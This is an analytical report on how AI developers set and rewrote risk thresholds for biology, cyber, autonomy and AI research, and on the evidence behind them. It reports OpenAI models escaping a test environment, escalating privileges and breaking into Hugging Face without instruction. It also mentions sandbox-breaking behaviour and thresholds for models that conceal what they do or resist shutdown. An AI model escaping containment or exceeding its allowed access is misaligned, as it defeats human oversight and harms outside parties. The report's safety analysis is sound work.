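OpenAI also treated failure differently in biology and cyber. GPT-5.2-Codex fell short on consistency, which was enough to keep it below High in cyber. The same model scored below the experts' median on ProtocolQA, but OpenAI still treated it as High in biology. One possible explanation is that an attacker doesn't need the skill ProtocolQA measures, as Epoch AI's criticism suggests. Another is that OpenAI wanted more evidence of safety in biology than in cyber. OpenAI's published results don't distinguish between these explanations.

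## Missing and rewritten thresholds for autonomy and cyber

Even a good test cannot lead to a flag if the developer has set no threshold for the danger it measures. In 2025 OpenAI had no threshold for models that could copy themselves or work for long periods without direction, and Anthropic had none for cyberattacks. Both had thresholds for AI research, but Anthropic rewrote its own several times as its models improved. Some flags may have been late or absent because of how the companies wrote their policies.

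### Why OpenAI tracks some dangers and only studies others

OpenAI sets High and Critical thresholds only for dangers it calls Tracked Categories, which must meet five criteria:

- Plausible: OpenAI can identify a path from the capability to severe harm.
- Measurable: tests exist, or OpenAI can build them, that closely track the potential for that harm.
- Severe: the harm could be large enough to meet the framework's definition of severe harm.
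- Net new: the same people could not have caused the harm at that scale or cost with the tools of 2021.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people would feel the harm at once, or nobody would have a feasible way to stop it.

In April 2025, OpenAI split its Model Autonomy category into three and kept only AI self-improvement as a Tracked Category. The other two, long-range autonomy and "autonomous replication and adaptation", became Research Categories, which have no High or Critical level. Replication here means a model can survive, copy itself, resist shutdown and acquire the resources to keep running.

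OpenAI explained that it did not yet understand well enough how long-range autonomy and replication would lead to severe harm. It kept self-improvement as a Tracked Category because a rapid, hard-to-track acceleration in AI progress seemed plausible, new and possibly irreversible. Under the framework, long-range autonomy matters only if a model is already High or Critical in another category, in which case OpenAI must report on its safeguards against the model acting on its own. OpenAI's planned response to replication is to make it a Tracked Category.

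In the same revision, OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons from the tracked list to the Research Categories, although it considered nuclear risks especially severe. It pointed out that much of the necessary knowledge is classified, so it cannot fully study the problem, and that fissile material is hard to get.

The case for this approach is that a threshold nobody can test would produce arbitrary flags. But OpenAI accepted imperfect tests in biology and could have done the same for autonomy, for which Anthropic had an imperfect test.

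### Anthropic's cyber entry without a threshold

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) that took effect on 14 May 2025, shortly before the release of Claude Opus 4, had formal thresholds in two areas, CBRN weapons and autonomous AI research. Cyber was the only entry in a separate list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. It covered models that could significantly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks, but Anthropic wrote that the exact threshold and safeguards were "not clear at present".

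Anthropic promised to consult experts, test its models before or after release, and consider restricting access to models with advanced cyber skills, but no test result could automatically trigger ASL-3.

Anthropic explains in the policy why it treated the two dangers differently. For CBRN weapons, it saw no clear reason to expect better defenses to offset the greater number of people who could do damage. For cyber, it thought stronger safeguards might turn out to be unnecessary, for example because defenders could use the same capabilities.

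Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. Version 3.0 has four thresholds, covering known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, sabotage by AI systems, and automated research. Neither version 3.0 nor version 3.4, which took effect in July, has a threshold for cyber. This is true only of Anthropic's voluntary policy, since the company handles legal requirements in separate documents, including a Frontier Compliance Framework.

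Anthropic has still restricted its models for cyber risk. In the September 2026 *System card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, it described their cyber capabilities as the strongest of any model it had released. Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, whose filters block some harmless cyber requests along with dangerous ones, but Anthropic limits direct access to Mythos to vetted people and organizations. It kept this arrangement for the next version in November, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2* (2026). A cyber flag would bring much the same measures, so a list of flags understates how seriously Anthropic takes cyber risk.

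### How Anthropic rewrote its autonomy and AI research thresholds

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, had an autonomy threshold for replication and adaptation. In October 2024, Anthropic downgraded it to a checkpoint, which prompts more testing and faster preparation but does not trigger stronger safeguards. Anthropic had concluded that these capabilities did not require ASL-3 safeguards at the levels it first considered. It added a threshold for AI research in the same revision.

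As of May 2025, a model reached the checkpoint if it could do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. METR's estimates put the leading models' 50% time horizons inside that range from August 2025 and above it by February 2026. If Anthropic had kept an autonomy threshold at about this level, it might have had to flag a model for autonomy within a year of flagging one for biology. The date is uncertain because succeeding at METR's tasks half the time is easier than doing a wide range of tasks reliably.

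The May 2025 policy had two AI research thresholds above the checkpoint. A model reached the lower one, AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. The company then had to apply ASL-3 security and argue in writing that it had dealt with the risks of a model pursuing its own goals.

The higher threshold, AI R&D-5, concerned the pace of progress. Anthropic estimated that between 2018 and 2024 the computing power used to train leading models grew by a factor of 4.2 a year, while better algorithms contributed a further factor of 2.8 and improvements after training a factor of 3. Multiplied together, these give about 35-fold progress a year. Two years of such progress in one year would be a factor of 35 squared, or 1,225, which Anthropic rounded to 1,000.

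On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross AI R&D-4, its entry-level researcher threshold. It said that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required judgments "more subjective than we would like". Anthropic had flagged biological risk because it could not rule the danger out. The same rule applied to AI research, so a precautionary flag there may have been close. Two weeks later, Anthropic dropped AI R&D-4 in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy and kept only the threshold for the pace of progress.

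A flag would have changed little in practice, though the timing of the rewrite looks convenient. Anthropic already had ASL-3 security and had committed to publishing a sabotage risk report for every new model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. Together, these covered much of what AI R&D-4 required. As a general reason for the rewrite, Anthropic said that fixed capability levels had proved far more ambiguous than it expected.

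The new sabotage threshold is the closest the policy comes to a threshold for autonomy in the wider sense. It applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets, along with a moderate ability to pursue goals independently and conceal what they are doing. Whether a model meets the threshold therefore depends on how a company uses it as well as on what it can do.

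The wording of the AI research threshold kept changing after February.

| Policy in force from | AI research threshold |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | Lower: automate an entry-level researcher. Higher: two years of progress in one |
| February 2026 | A model could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| April 2026 | Clarified: capabilities must improve twice as fast; doubling researchers' productivity is not enough |
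| July 2026 | Replace all research staff at a competitive cost, or double the pace of progress with AI as a plausible major cause |

Under the July version, Anthropic can reach the threshold in two ways. The first is that its models become able to replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is that the company "observe or expect" capabilities to improve twice as fast as they would without much help from AI, and twice as fast as in any earlier period of at least three model generations. The second also requires that AI plausibly be a major cause of the doubling and that the trend seem likely to lead to even faster progress.

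If progress would have slowed sharply without AI, but AI kept it steady, Anthropic would not consider the threshold met, though earlier readers might have counted this case. Anthropic wanted to capture the start of rapid self-improvement, and conceded that this had "proven difficult to operationalize".

OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement is much higher. A model reaches it if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it helps produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time the same progress took in 2024. OpenAI's example of a generation is the step from o1 to o3. The faster pace must last for several months. Doubling the pace of progress could therefore meet Anthropic's threshold but fall well short of OpenAI's.

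### Anthropic's announcement in November 2026

OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex below its High threshold for self-improvement in February 2026, and does not appear to have announced since then that any model met it. Anthropic's position changed within a few weeks in the autumn.

On 1 September, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 was well below the level of its human researchers and engineers, and that the model's effect on the company's progress was in line with current trends. Three weeks later, in the *System card* for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic reported no sustained doubling of the pace of development that it could attribute to AI.

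METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) then gave an outside view, based on 11 weeks of access to internal data and interviews with staff. METR found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That figure included unreleased models. Without them, it would have been about 1.7, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

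80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems) reports METR's best guess that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. If the pace doubled, that estimate would mean AI alone raised it to 1.8 times its earlier level.

Outsiders cannot check that estimate properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)). He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell by how much.

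Employees' estimates of their own productivity are a poor substitute for measuring progress. Employees using Anthropic's best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, but the company's models improved only about twice as fast. People may overestimate how much a tool helps them, and faster work on some tasks does not speed up the other work that progress depends on. OpenAI's High threshold, which compares a model to an engineering assistant for every researcher, would be easier to meet than Anthropic's if judged by such estimates.

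In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR called it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's threshold by mid-July, but agreed that they posed a low risk of catastrophe. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra concluded from METR's findings that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

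On 10 November, Anthropic told investors in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models" (quoted in Zinner 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). A day earlier, it had written that Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because the policy counts the progress Anthropic expects as well as what it has observed.

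Anthropic's filing came almost 18 months after its biology flag. It is a stronger claim, because the biology flag was only precautionary. But the filing concerns the company's pace of research, so it isn't a finding that a particular model met a threshold for automated AI research.

Anthropic later postponed the first stage of training its next generation of models from November to January to improve security and alignment. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the delay precautionary and said no incident or specific concern had prompted it (HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*).

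### Why biology had thresholds early

METR introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, and Anthropic published the first that September. Anthropic later recalled that language models were then "essentially chat interfaces". A company planning for the dangers of a chatbot would naturally think of harmful advice before automated attacks. Anthropic explained its original policy with the example of a model whose knowledge of biology could help someone make a weapon.

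Governments seem to have asked for more than biology. The voluntary commitments that leading AI companies made to the White House in July 2023 named biological, chemical and radiological risks, as well as cyber capabilities and models that copy themselves. In December 2025, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared the policies of 12 companies. Of these, 11 covered biological weapons and at least 10 covered cyberattacks. Only half named AI research, and METR's summary lists replication as a separate danger for just one, the coding company Magic.

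Specialists probably made more difference. To write a threshold, a company needs someone who can describe how an attack would happen and build a test for it. Biosecurity groups such as SecureBio and Gryphon Scientific could do both, and RAND had also studied how AI might help with biological attacks. Their work helped biological risk meet OpenAI's criteria that a risk be plausible and measurable. Nuclear weapons are at least as frightening as biological ones, but much of the expertise is classified, and OpenAI stopped setting thresholds for them.

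Those specialists have to be paid, so funding for biosecurity probably influenced which tests existed and therefore which thresholds companies could write. This is an inference, since Anthropic and OpenAI both list expert advice and outside research among the influences on their choice of dangers, but neither lists funding.

Some researchers thought the evidence did not justify so much concern about biology. Peppin, Reuel and colleagues concluded in their review that the language models then available posed no immediate biological risk, and that much of the research was speculative or immature. Attention to biology could also sustain itself, because companies that pay for more biology tests find more worrying results, which then justify still more tests.

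Anthropic replies that it wrote its policy for risks that did not yet exist but could emerge quickly. A threshold for a future danger needs less support than a claim that the danger has arrived, so the lack of an immediate risk in early 2025 is a weak objection to a biology threshold. The reply is a less convincing defense of having no cyber threshold. Anthropic could have written an equally cautious one for cyber while it worked out the details, and it has since restricted its models for cyber risk without a threshold.

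### The cyber thresholds that did exist

OpenAI had thresholds for both biology and cyber throughout, so missing thresholds cannot explain why it flagged cyber risk almost seven months after biological risk. Google also had a cyber threshold, and raised an alert under it before any of the biology flags.

| Developer, mid-2025 | Biology | Cyber | AI research | Autonomy in the wider sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
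| OpenAI | Thresholds | Thresholds | Thresholds | Research only |
| Anthropic | Thresholds | Ongoing assessment | Thresholds | Checkpoint only |
| Google | Thresholds | Thresholds | Thresholds | Deceptive alignment |

Missing thresholds best explain the lack of earlier flags for replication and long-range autonomy, where OpenAI had no level for a model to reach. They explain the lack of earlier flags for AI research less well, because OpenAI and Anthropic had thresholds there all along. Where those thresholds were set matters more. Anthropic dropped its lower threshold, which may have delayed a flag by several months.

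Anthropic made no formal cyber flag later because it had no cyber threshold, but having one probably wouldn't have changed which risk it flagged first. Claude Opus 4, released nine months before OpenAI's first cyber flag, probably would not have met a threshold as demanding as OpenAI's.

This explanation also partly depends on the others. OpenAI set no thresholds for replication and long-range autonomy partly because it could not yet test for them rigorously, and Anthropic set none for cyber partly because defenders might benefit. Weak tests or a less urgent danger can therefore lead to a missing threshold, which can in turn explain a missing flag.

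## Google's opposite order: the cyber alert came first

In spring 2025 Google had thresholds for both CBRN weapons and cyberattacks, and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached only the cyber alert. Biological risk therefore isn't always flagged first, although Google's thresholds and its way of warning about them differed from OpenAI's.

### Two thresholds about helping an attacker

Both critical levels that mattered in 2025 concerned how much a model helps a human attacker. Google defined them as follows when it tested Gemini 2.5 Pro.

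| | CBRN Uplift Level 1 | Cyber Uplift Level 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Help required | Significant assistance with scientific protocols that have both peaceful and harmful uses | Significant assistance with high-impact cyberattacks |
| Who receives it | Someone with few resources | Any attacker |
| Result | A substantially greater ability to cause mass casualties | Total costs or resources fall by a factor of ten or more |
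| Compared with | Using no generative AI | Using the AI technology and tools of 2024 |

High-impact attacks include stealing sensitive data from well-defended organizations and causing large, predictable damage to critical national infrastructure.

Unlike OpenAI, Google put automated attacks in a separate level, Cyber Autonomy Level 1. A model would reach it by drastically cutting the cost of complete attacks on poorly defended organizations, for example by fully automating them. Gemini 2.5 Pro didn't reach the alert threshold for that level, so Google's first cyber alert concerned only assistance with attacks.

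The cyber alert came first even though the cyber uplift level, as written, looks harder to reach than the CBRN one. Any advantage over working without a chatbot counted toward the CBRN level, whereas in cyber a model had to cut costs to a tenth of what attackers could already achieve with the AI of 2024.

### How Google tested the two dangers

Google used two sets of cyber challenges. One, the autonomous offense suite, consisted of capture-the-flag puzzles, and Google used its results only for the autonomy level. A model that does badly on the puzzles can't automate an attack, but it might still speed up a human at stages the suite doesn't cover.

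To test for the uplift level, Google used about 50 challenges from an outside vendor, covering reconnaissance, building tools, using tools and staying hidden. Google reasoned that automating even part of this work could let attackers manage with fewer resources. It rated the challenges easy, medium or hard, corresponding to the skill levels of a college student, a graduate student and an experienced professional.

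| | Gemini 2.5 Pro, spring 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, August 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous offense, easy | 75 of 76 | 73 of 76 | Retired |
| Autonomous offense, medium | 10 of 13 | 13 of 13 | Retired |
| Autonomous offense, hard | 1 of 13 | 3 of 13 | Retired |
| Key skills, medium | 11 of 28 | 17 of 28 | Not the focus of testing |
| Key skills, hard | 4 of 12 | 4 of 12 | 11 of 12 |
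| Complete attacks, new set | Not yet in use | Not yet in use | 0 of 13 |
| Cyber uplift alert | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| CBRN alert | No | Yes | No |

Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the cyber alert threshold even though it failed eight of the 12 hard challenges in key skills. Google thought revised versions might reach the critical level over the next few months, so it began testing more often and sped up its work on safeguards. An updated version in May did about as well.

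Deep Think solved all the medium puzzles in the offense suite and six more of the medium key-skills challenges, but no more of the hard ones. Google had made a few of the key-skills challenges more realistic and therefore harder. Interim results from outside testers suggested that the model's cyber abilities were similar to those of earlier models.

Biology had no comparable score. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat earlier Gemini models on every multiple-choice test Google published results for, but Google did not treat a high score as proof of danger. Experts also judged the model's answers to open questions about different stages of an attack. They found the answers more detailed and accurate than before, and Google thought the model might lower some barriers. However, the model did not yet "consistently or completely enable progress through key bottleneck stages", the difficult steps in an attack. Users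 could already get much of the same material from Gemini 2.0.

In August, Google described Deep Think's answers to the open questions in almost the same words, including the failure to get an attacker through every bottleneck. Google said the main reasons for the alert were the model's general capabilities and an additional exercise. In that exercise, eight experts from inside Google and seven from outside worked through selected scenarios, looking at everything an attacker with few resources would need. They then estimated how much the model would raise a motivated attacker's chance of success and how much time it would save. They disagreed about the attacker's chances without the model, but thought the model gave substantial uplift over web searches in some parts of the process.

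The CBRN alert therefore followed a change in method as well as a new model. Early signs in Google's regular tests gave it some reason to look more closely and partly guided its choice of scenarios. But Google reported no such exercise for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If the same 15 people had examined that model in the spring, they might also have put it above the alert threshold, and the two alerts would have come at the same time.

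### The September 2025 rewrite

Google rewrote both definitions seven weeks after the Deep Think alert. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) explained in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that Google had "sharpened" them to identify the threats that warrant its strictest measures.

Under the new definitions, a model reaches the CBRN level if the help it gives to people with low to medium resources adds expected harm "at severe scale" in a set of reference scenarios. It reaches the cyber level if its help with high-impact attacks adds expected harm on the same scale. Google now measured the added harm for both levels against a world without generative AI, which removed the tougher comparison for cyber. It also dropped the separate level for cyber autonomy.

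For Gemini 3 Pro, the CBRN alert lapsed and the cyber alert stayed, although a focus on expected harm might be expected to make biology more prominent. Google had much firmer information about cyber harm. It had studied more than ten of the most damaging cyberattacks of the past 15 years, and experts had estimated the cost of each stage and how much of it AI might automate. Google called its estimates of harm from CBRN attacks highly uncertain because there was so little historical data.

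The biological evidence on Gemini 3 Pro was also fairly reassuring. Experts who probed the model found it mostly saved time by summarizing public information. Outside testers thought it might save time for people with technical training but was of little use, and sometimes a hindrance, to people with less. Google also considered preliminary results from Panoplia Laboratories' laboratory trial with novices, some of whom used language models including Gemini 2.5 Pro.

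In cyber, Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges. Google said its Gemini 2.5 models had solved six, more than the four it had reported for Deep Think. Gemini 3 Pro found unintended shortcuts in two challenges, but Google's experts thought it could probably have solved both without them. This score put the model over the alert threshold. Google then tested it on 13 harder challenges that simulated complete, multistage attacks, and it finished none of them. Google cited these failures as evidence that the model remained below the critical level.

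Google did not say whether Deep Think would have reached the CBRN alert under the new definition, so it is hard to tell whether the alert lapsed because of the wording or the model. In February 2026, Google tested Gemini 3.1 Pro for CBRN risk in Deep Think mode and found its information "highly accurate and actionable", whereas Gemini 3 Pro's had been only "occasionally actionable". The information still left out too much about the critical stages, and Google placed the model below the alert. A newer model in the same mode had thus stayed below an alert that its predecessor reached six months earlier, most likely because Google had changed the definition.

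Gemini 3.1 Pro was better at cyber tasks than Gemini 3 Pro, but it also stayed between the alert and critical levels. Deep Think mode did not help, and it performed considerably worse once Google took computing costs into account.

### A lower line for biology in 2026

In April 2026 Google added Tracked Capability Levels, which sit below its Critical Capability Levels and concern less extreme harm. A model reaches the tracked level for CBRN if its help creates a material risk of attacks with "significant but not severe harm". Google set no tracked level for cyber. A model can now reach a biology threshold at a lower level of harm than any cyber threshold, so Google is more likely to flag biology first than it was in 2025.

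The new line made no difference at first. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash*, Gemini 3.7 Flash reached no tracked or critical level, and its successor had no meaningful new capabilities. With Gemini 4 Argon, Google could not rule out that the model was approaching the critical level in either cyber or CBRN, so neither came first. But when Google introduced Argon on 30 September, it at first gave access only to trusted cybersecurity partners because of the model's advanced cyber capabilities, according to The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon*.

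### How Google's order bears on the explanations

When Google assessed whether its models could help an attacker in biology and in cybersecurity, the cyber alert came first. This weakens the argument that biological risk must come first because language models learn biology from text, since they learn security from text too.

The explanation based on long tasks does better. It predicts that biology is no longer flagged first once the cyber threshold concerns assistance, and that complete attacks remain difficult for longer. Google's models reached the alert for assistance in spring 2025 but never reached the one for autonomy, and in November the best of them could not finish any of the new multistage attacks. The fit is imperfect because Google estimated assistance by having the model solve short challenges alone, so a model that could explain hacking but not do it would have scored badly.

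Google wrote that defenses against some CBRN threats are difficult to build, whereas automated defense might offset some of the danger in cyber. Despite this concern, it recommended the same level of security for models that reached either threshold, and the cyber alert still came first. The concern may have had more influence on the CBRN safeguards, which Google applied to both Deep Think and Gemini 3 Pro without finding that either had reached the critical level.

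Rising scores on biology questions made the danger hard for Anthropic and OpenAI to rule out. Google's scores rose too, but this did not automatically lead to a flag. In the spring, the company relied on its experts' finding that the model left gaps at the bottlenecks. How a biology test affects the order of flags therefore depends on what a company does after its models pass.

The wording of the thresholds best explains the order. When both fields had an assistance threshold, the order reversed, and after Google reworded the thresholds, one of the two alerts disappeared. But Google, unlike OpenAI, also had a formal early warning, which could have produced an early cyber alert by itself. The closest OpenAI came was to remark that the models before ChatGPT agent had been "on the cusp" of High, and that was about biology. This suggests that the definitions mattered as well as the early warning,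 though an offhand remark is weak evidence compared with a published alert.

### Why the case is weaker than it looks

Google hasn't published how far its alerts are below the critical levels, and the distance could differ between fields. Suppose the critical level is 100 points in both, and Google sets the alert at 50 points in cyber and 80 in CBRN. A model with 60 points in each field would trigger only the cyber alert, and a later model with 85 in each would trigger both. The alerts would then come in the order Google reported in 2025, even though each model was equally close to the critical level in both fields.

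The distance between the alert and the critical level seems to have differed between the two domains. Google's models stayed between the two cyber levels from spring 2025 until at least February 2026, although Google had thought they might reach the critical level within a few months. In CBRN, Google went from no alert to being unable to rule out the critical level in about three months. Deep Think was an unusually large advance, and Google later concluded that it had not reached the critical level, but the CBRN alert still gave much less warning than the cyber alert.

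AI research is a more extreme case. On RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks where a score of 1 equals a good human-written solution, Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 1.27 without reaching the alert for AI research. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the cyber alert with a third of the hard challenges solved. The difference may be justified, since RE-Bench covers only a small part of a researcher's job. But an alert in one field and none in another can't show which danger is closer. The commentator thezvi similarly complained that the Argon report often gave scores with "no way to tell what they meant".

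The two 2025 alerts also came from different kinds of evidence. The cyber evidence started with a count of solved challenges, which Google could repeat with each model, and experts also reviewed the results. The CBRN alert rested largely on the estimates of 15 people, and its date might have been different with another panel, or with the same panel a few months earlier.

An alert is also a weaker claim than the precautionary flags at Anthropic and OpenAI, and if alerts aren't counted, biology came first at Google too. The reversed order comes from one company and rests on two models released a few months apart. It shows that biology doesn't have to come first, but not how often cyber would come first if every developer used Google's definitions.

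## Whether real capability arrived in the order of the flags

Anthropic and OpenAI flagged biology first as a precaution, without claiming that their models had become dangerous there, so the order of the flags doesn't show which danger became real first. The best evidence is what people have done with the models. In biology, this comes from studies of beginners working on harmless stand-ins for dangerous work, while in cyber it comes from real attacks.

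### What novices did with the flagged models

Models help novices a great deal with written and computer-based work. In Anthropic's two-day planning trial, people with Claude Opus 4 wrote much better plans than people with only the internet. Anthropic pointed out that a similar experiment in 2023 had found no significant difference, and took its own result as a clearer warning sign. Zhang and colleagues found that models made novices about four times as accurate on computer-based tasks, and that novices with models beat experts on three of the four tests with an expert score. Models working alone often did better than novices using them, so the novices weren't getting all the help they could have.

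Much less evidence exists on laboratory work. Anthropic saw no uplift in its 2024 pilot, but only eight people took part. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports the largest public trial, which the research group Active Site ran in the summer of 2025. Google considered preliminary results from the group, formerly called Panoplia Laboratories, when it assessed Gemini 3 Pro.

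This trial was nearly a direct test of the early flags. The 77 people in the model group could use Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had flagged a month earlier. For the last two weeks they could also use GPT-5, which OpenAI treated as High in biology. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Another 76 people had only the internet. Active Site gave both groups goals and a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions, and let them attempt each task as often as they liked. The trial mainly measured how many people completed three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

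| | Models and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Rate the researchers had assumed | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Rate that outside forecasters expected | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

A difference of one person is almost no evidence about whether the models helped, but the counts do limit how large the benefit could have been. By a rough calculation, they are compatible with anything from about 10 percentage points worse with models to 7 points better. The 15-point gain that outside forecasters expected is well outside that range.

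A large relative gain is still possible, because a trial of this size would have had only a 36% chance of detecting a rise in the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%, which is almost double. A company worried about rare disasters should care about a doubling even from a low base, because twice as many of the people who tried would succeed.

The researchers also pooled all five tasks in the trial, including two outside the core sequence. They estimated that models made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The best guess is therefore a modest benefit, but the models may have had no effect or made success slightly less likely. The researchers added this analysis afterwards because so few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than one planned in advance.

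Partial progress also suggests some benefit. The model group was ahead at 21 of the 22 tracked steps, and its members succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. Among participants who attended nearly every session, the model group's advantage in growing cells was statistically significant (79.7% against 62.5%). However, that was one of several comparisons, and none of the other tasks showed a significant difference.

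Zhang and colleagues' estimate for computer-based tasks has an interval of 2.63 to 6.87, which starts just above the top of Active Site's interval. The comparison is loose because the two studies measured different tasks with different people, but it suggests that in mid-2025 a model's success on written biology was a poor predictor of what a beginner could do with that model in a laboratory.

A co-author of the trial, writing for METR (2026), reported that the result surprised most specialists and led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat. He also warned that nobody yet knows whether trials like this overstate or understate real-world effects. Participants had four hours of training in using models, and 40% of the model group never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped the model identify what had gone wrong. A determined attacker might learn to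 use the models better and would have more time than the trial's eight weeks of half-days.

But attackers would also have to find their own materials and equipment, which Active Site provided to participants. They would have to combine the tasks into a single project, whereas participants did simplified versions separately. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because some laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching than by reading.

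Anthropic and OpenAI had said only that they could not rule out the danger, so none of this makes the early flags mistakes. But the best available test of the models they flagged did not find the danger.

### Bad advice or unpractised hands

Newer models could make a large difference if the novices in the trial failed because the models gave them bad advice, but may not help much if the novices failed because laboratory work takes hands-on practice.

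Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reexamined the participants' conversations and notebooks to find out. They focused on a part of the DNA task that people could do entirely on a computer: choosing the right pieces and a method for joining them. The original analysis counted 56 people in the model group as having requested the right pieces. Only 12 of them went on to succeed, so the laboratory work looked like the main obstacle.

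But many of the 56 had also requested wrong pieces, and then used the wrong ones. According to the notebooks, only 29 people used both the right pieces and a suitable method in their final attempt. The success rate at the hands-on stage might therefore have been as high as 41% (12 of 29), about twice the 21% calculated from all 56.

If all 60 people who requested materials had started with a correct plan and succeeded at that rate, about 25 would have finished this task. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the laboratory. Those 25 would still have had to produce the virus, which most people also failed to do.

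Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. They expect future trials to find more uplift. This prediction is reasonable, but it is based only on newer models' answers to questions. No published trial of this size has yet had beginners use the improved advice in the lab.

Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models, so the strongest laboratory evidence about biology concerns models more than a year old. According to the co-author's post for METR, Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. He thought finding skilled staff was a bigger obstacle than money, and proposed running such trials about every six months.

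### Attacks on real systems

Cyber has no large trial of this kind, but it has more evidence from outside the laboratory. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80–90% of the tactical work in a Chinese state-sponsored spying campaign it disclosed in November 2025. That figure doesn't measure the damage done, and a state-sponsored group has skills and money that a beginner lacks. Still, these were real attackers, and Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025, almost five months before OpenAI raised its first cyber flag.

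The reaction to Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026 was much stronger. According to SecureBio, Anthropic first gave the model to selected companies and government agencies so that they could find and repair weaknesses before attackers had similar tools. About two months later, Anthropic released Fable to the public, and officials feared that users would get around its safeguards. The Commerce Department reportedly gave the company 90 minutes to bar foreign nationals, and Anthropic withdrew Fable worldwide. The department has since lifted its restrictions but can reimpose them.

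Results on real software are better evidence of capability than officials' alarm, since the officials could have been wrong. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, said that Mythos 5.2 found roughly twice as much as Mythos 5.1 when his team used each to search for vulnerabilities, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Mozilla had worked with Anthropic all year to make its Firefox browser more secure. In Anthropic's own test, the model rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known vulnerabilities. That result is less convincing because the training data may have included descriptions of some of them.

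OpenAI's models went further in July 2026, when they broke into Hugging Face during a test, although nobody had told them to attack another company. CSIS reports that the models used a previously unknown flaw to get out of the test environment, gained greater privileges and moved from system to system.

CSIS gives two reasons why cyber threats have become real faster than others. Attackers can do all their work online, and AI training favors skills that are easy to check. A computer can check within seconds whether a program works and reward the model accordingly. Someone has to carry out a laboratory procedure to learn whether it works, which may take days.

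In biology, there are reports of attempts but no comparable success. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who were using Claude in ways that could support weapons development, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026). War on the Rocks' *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, apparently referring to the same disclosure, mentions five cases in which users hid their countries while asking for help making pathogens or toxins more dangerous.

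These cases show that trained people have sought this kind of help, but not that Claude could have given them what they needed. These users also differ from the novice in the 2025 thresholds. The War on the Rocks article argues that AI already lets moderately skilled people alter existing viruses in dangerous ways, but that it cannot invent new ones from scratch or replace the materials and services needed to make them.

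### The case against cyber coming first

SecureBio's claim that cyber capabilities "came first" fits these events, but events may be a misleading guide because far more people attack computers than try to make biological weapons. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model lets one attacker in 100 succeed who would otherwise have failed. With 10,000 would-be hackers a year, the model would add 100 successful attacks a year. With ten would-be makers of biological weapons a year, it would add one success every ten years. Investigators would soon notice the cyber danger but not the biological one, even though the model was equally useful to both groups.

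The flags may also have hidden some of the biological danger. When Anthropic released Opus 4, its new restrictions covered CBRN weapons but not cyber, so someone who wanted help with a pathogen faced filters that a hacker did not. If the filters worked, they partly explain the lack of biological attacks, which is then weaker evidence of what the models could do.

Active Site's trial avoids both problems, because everyone in it was trying to succeed and the safety filters were off. The group using models still did no better at completing the core tasks. The two objections are good reasons not to treat the absence of an attack as proof of safety, but they aren't evidence that the models of 2025 were dangerous in biology.

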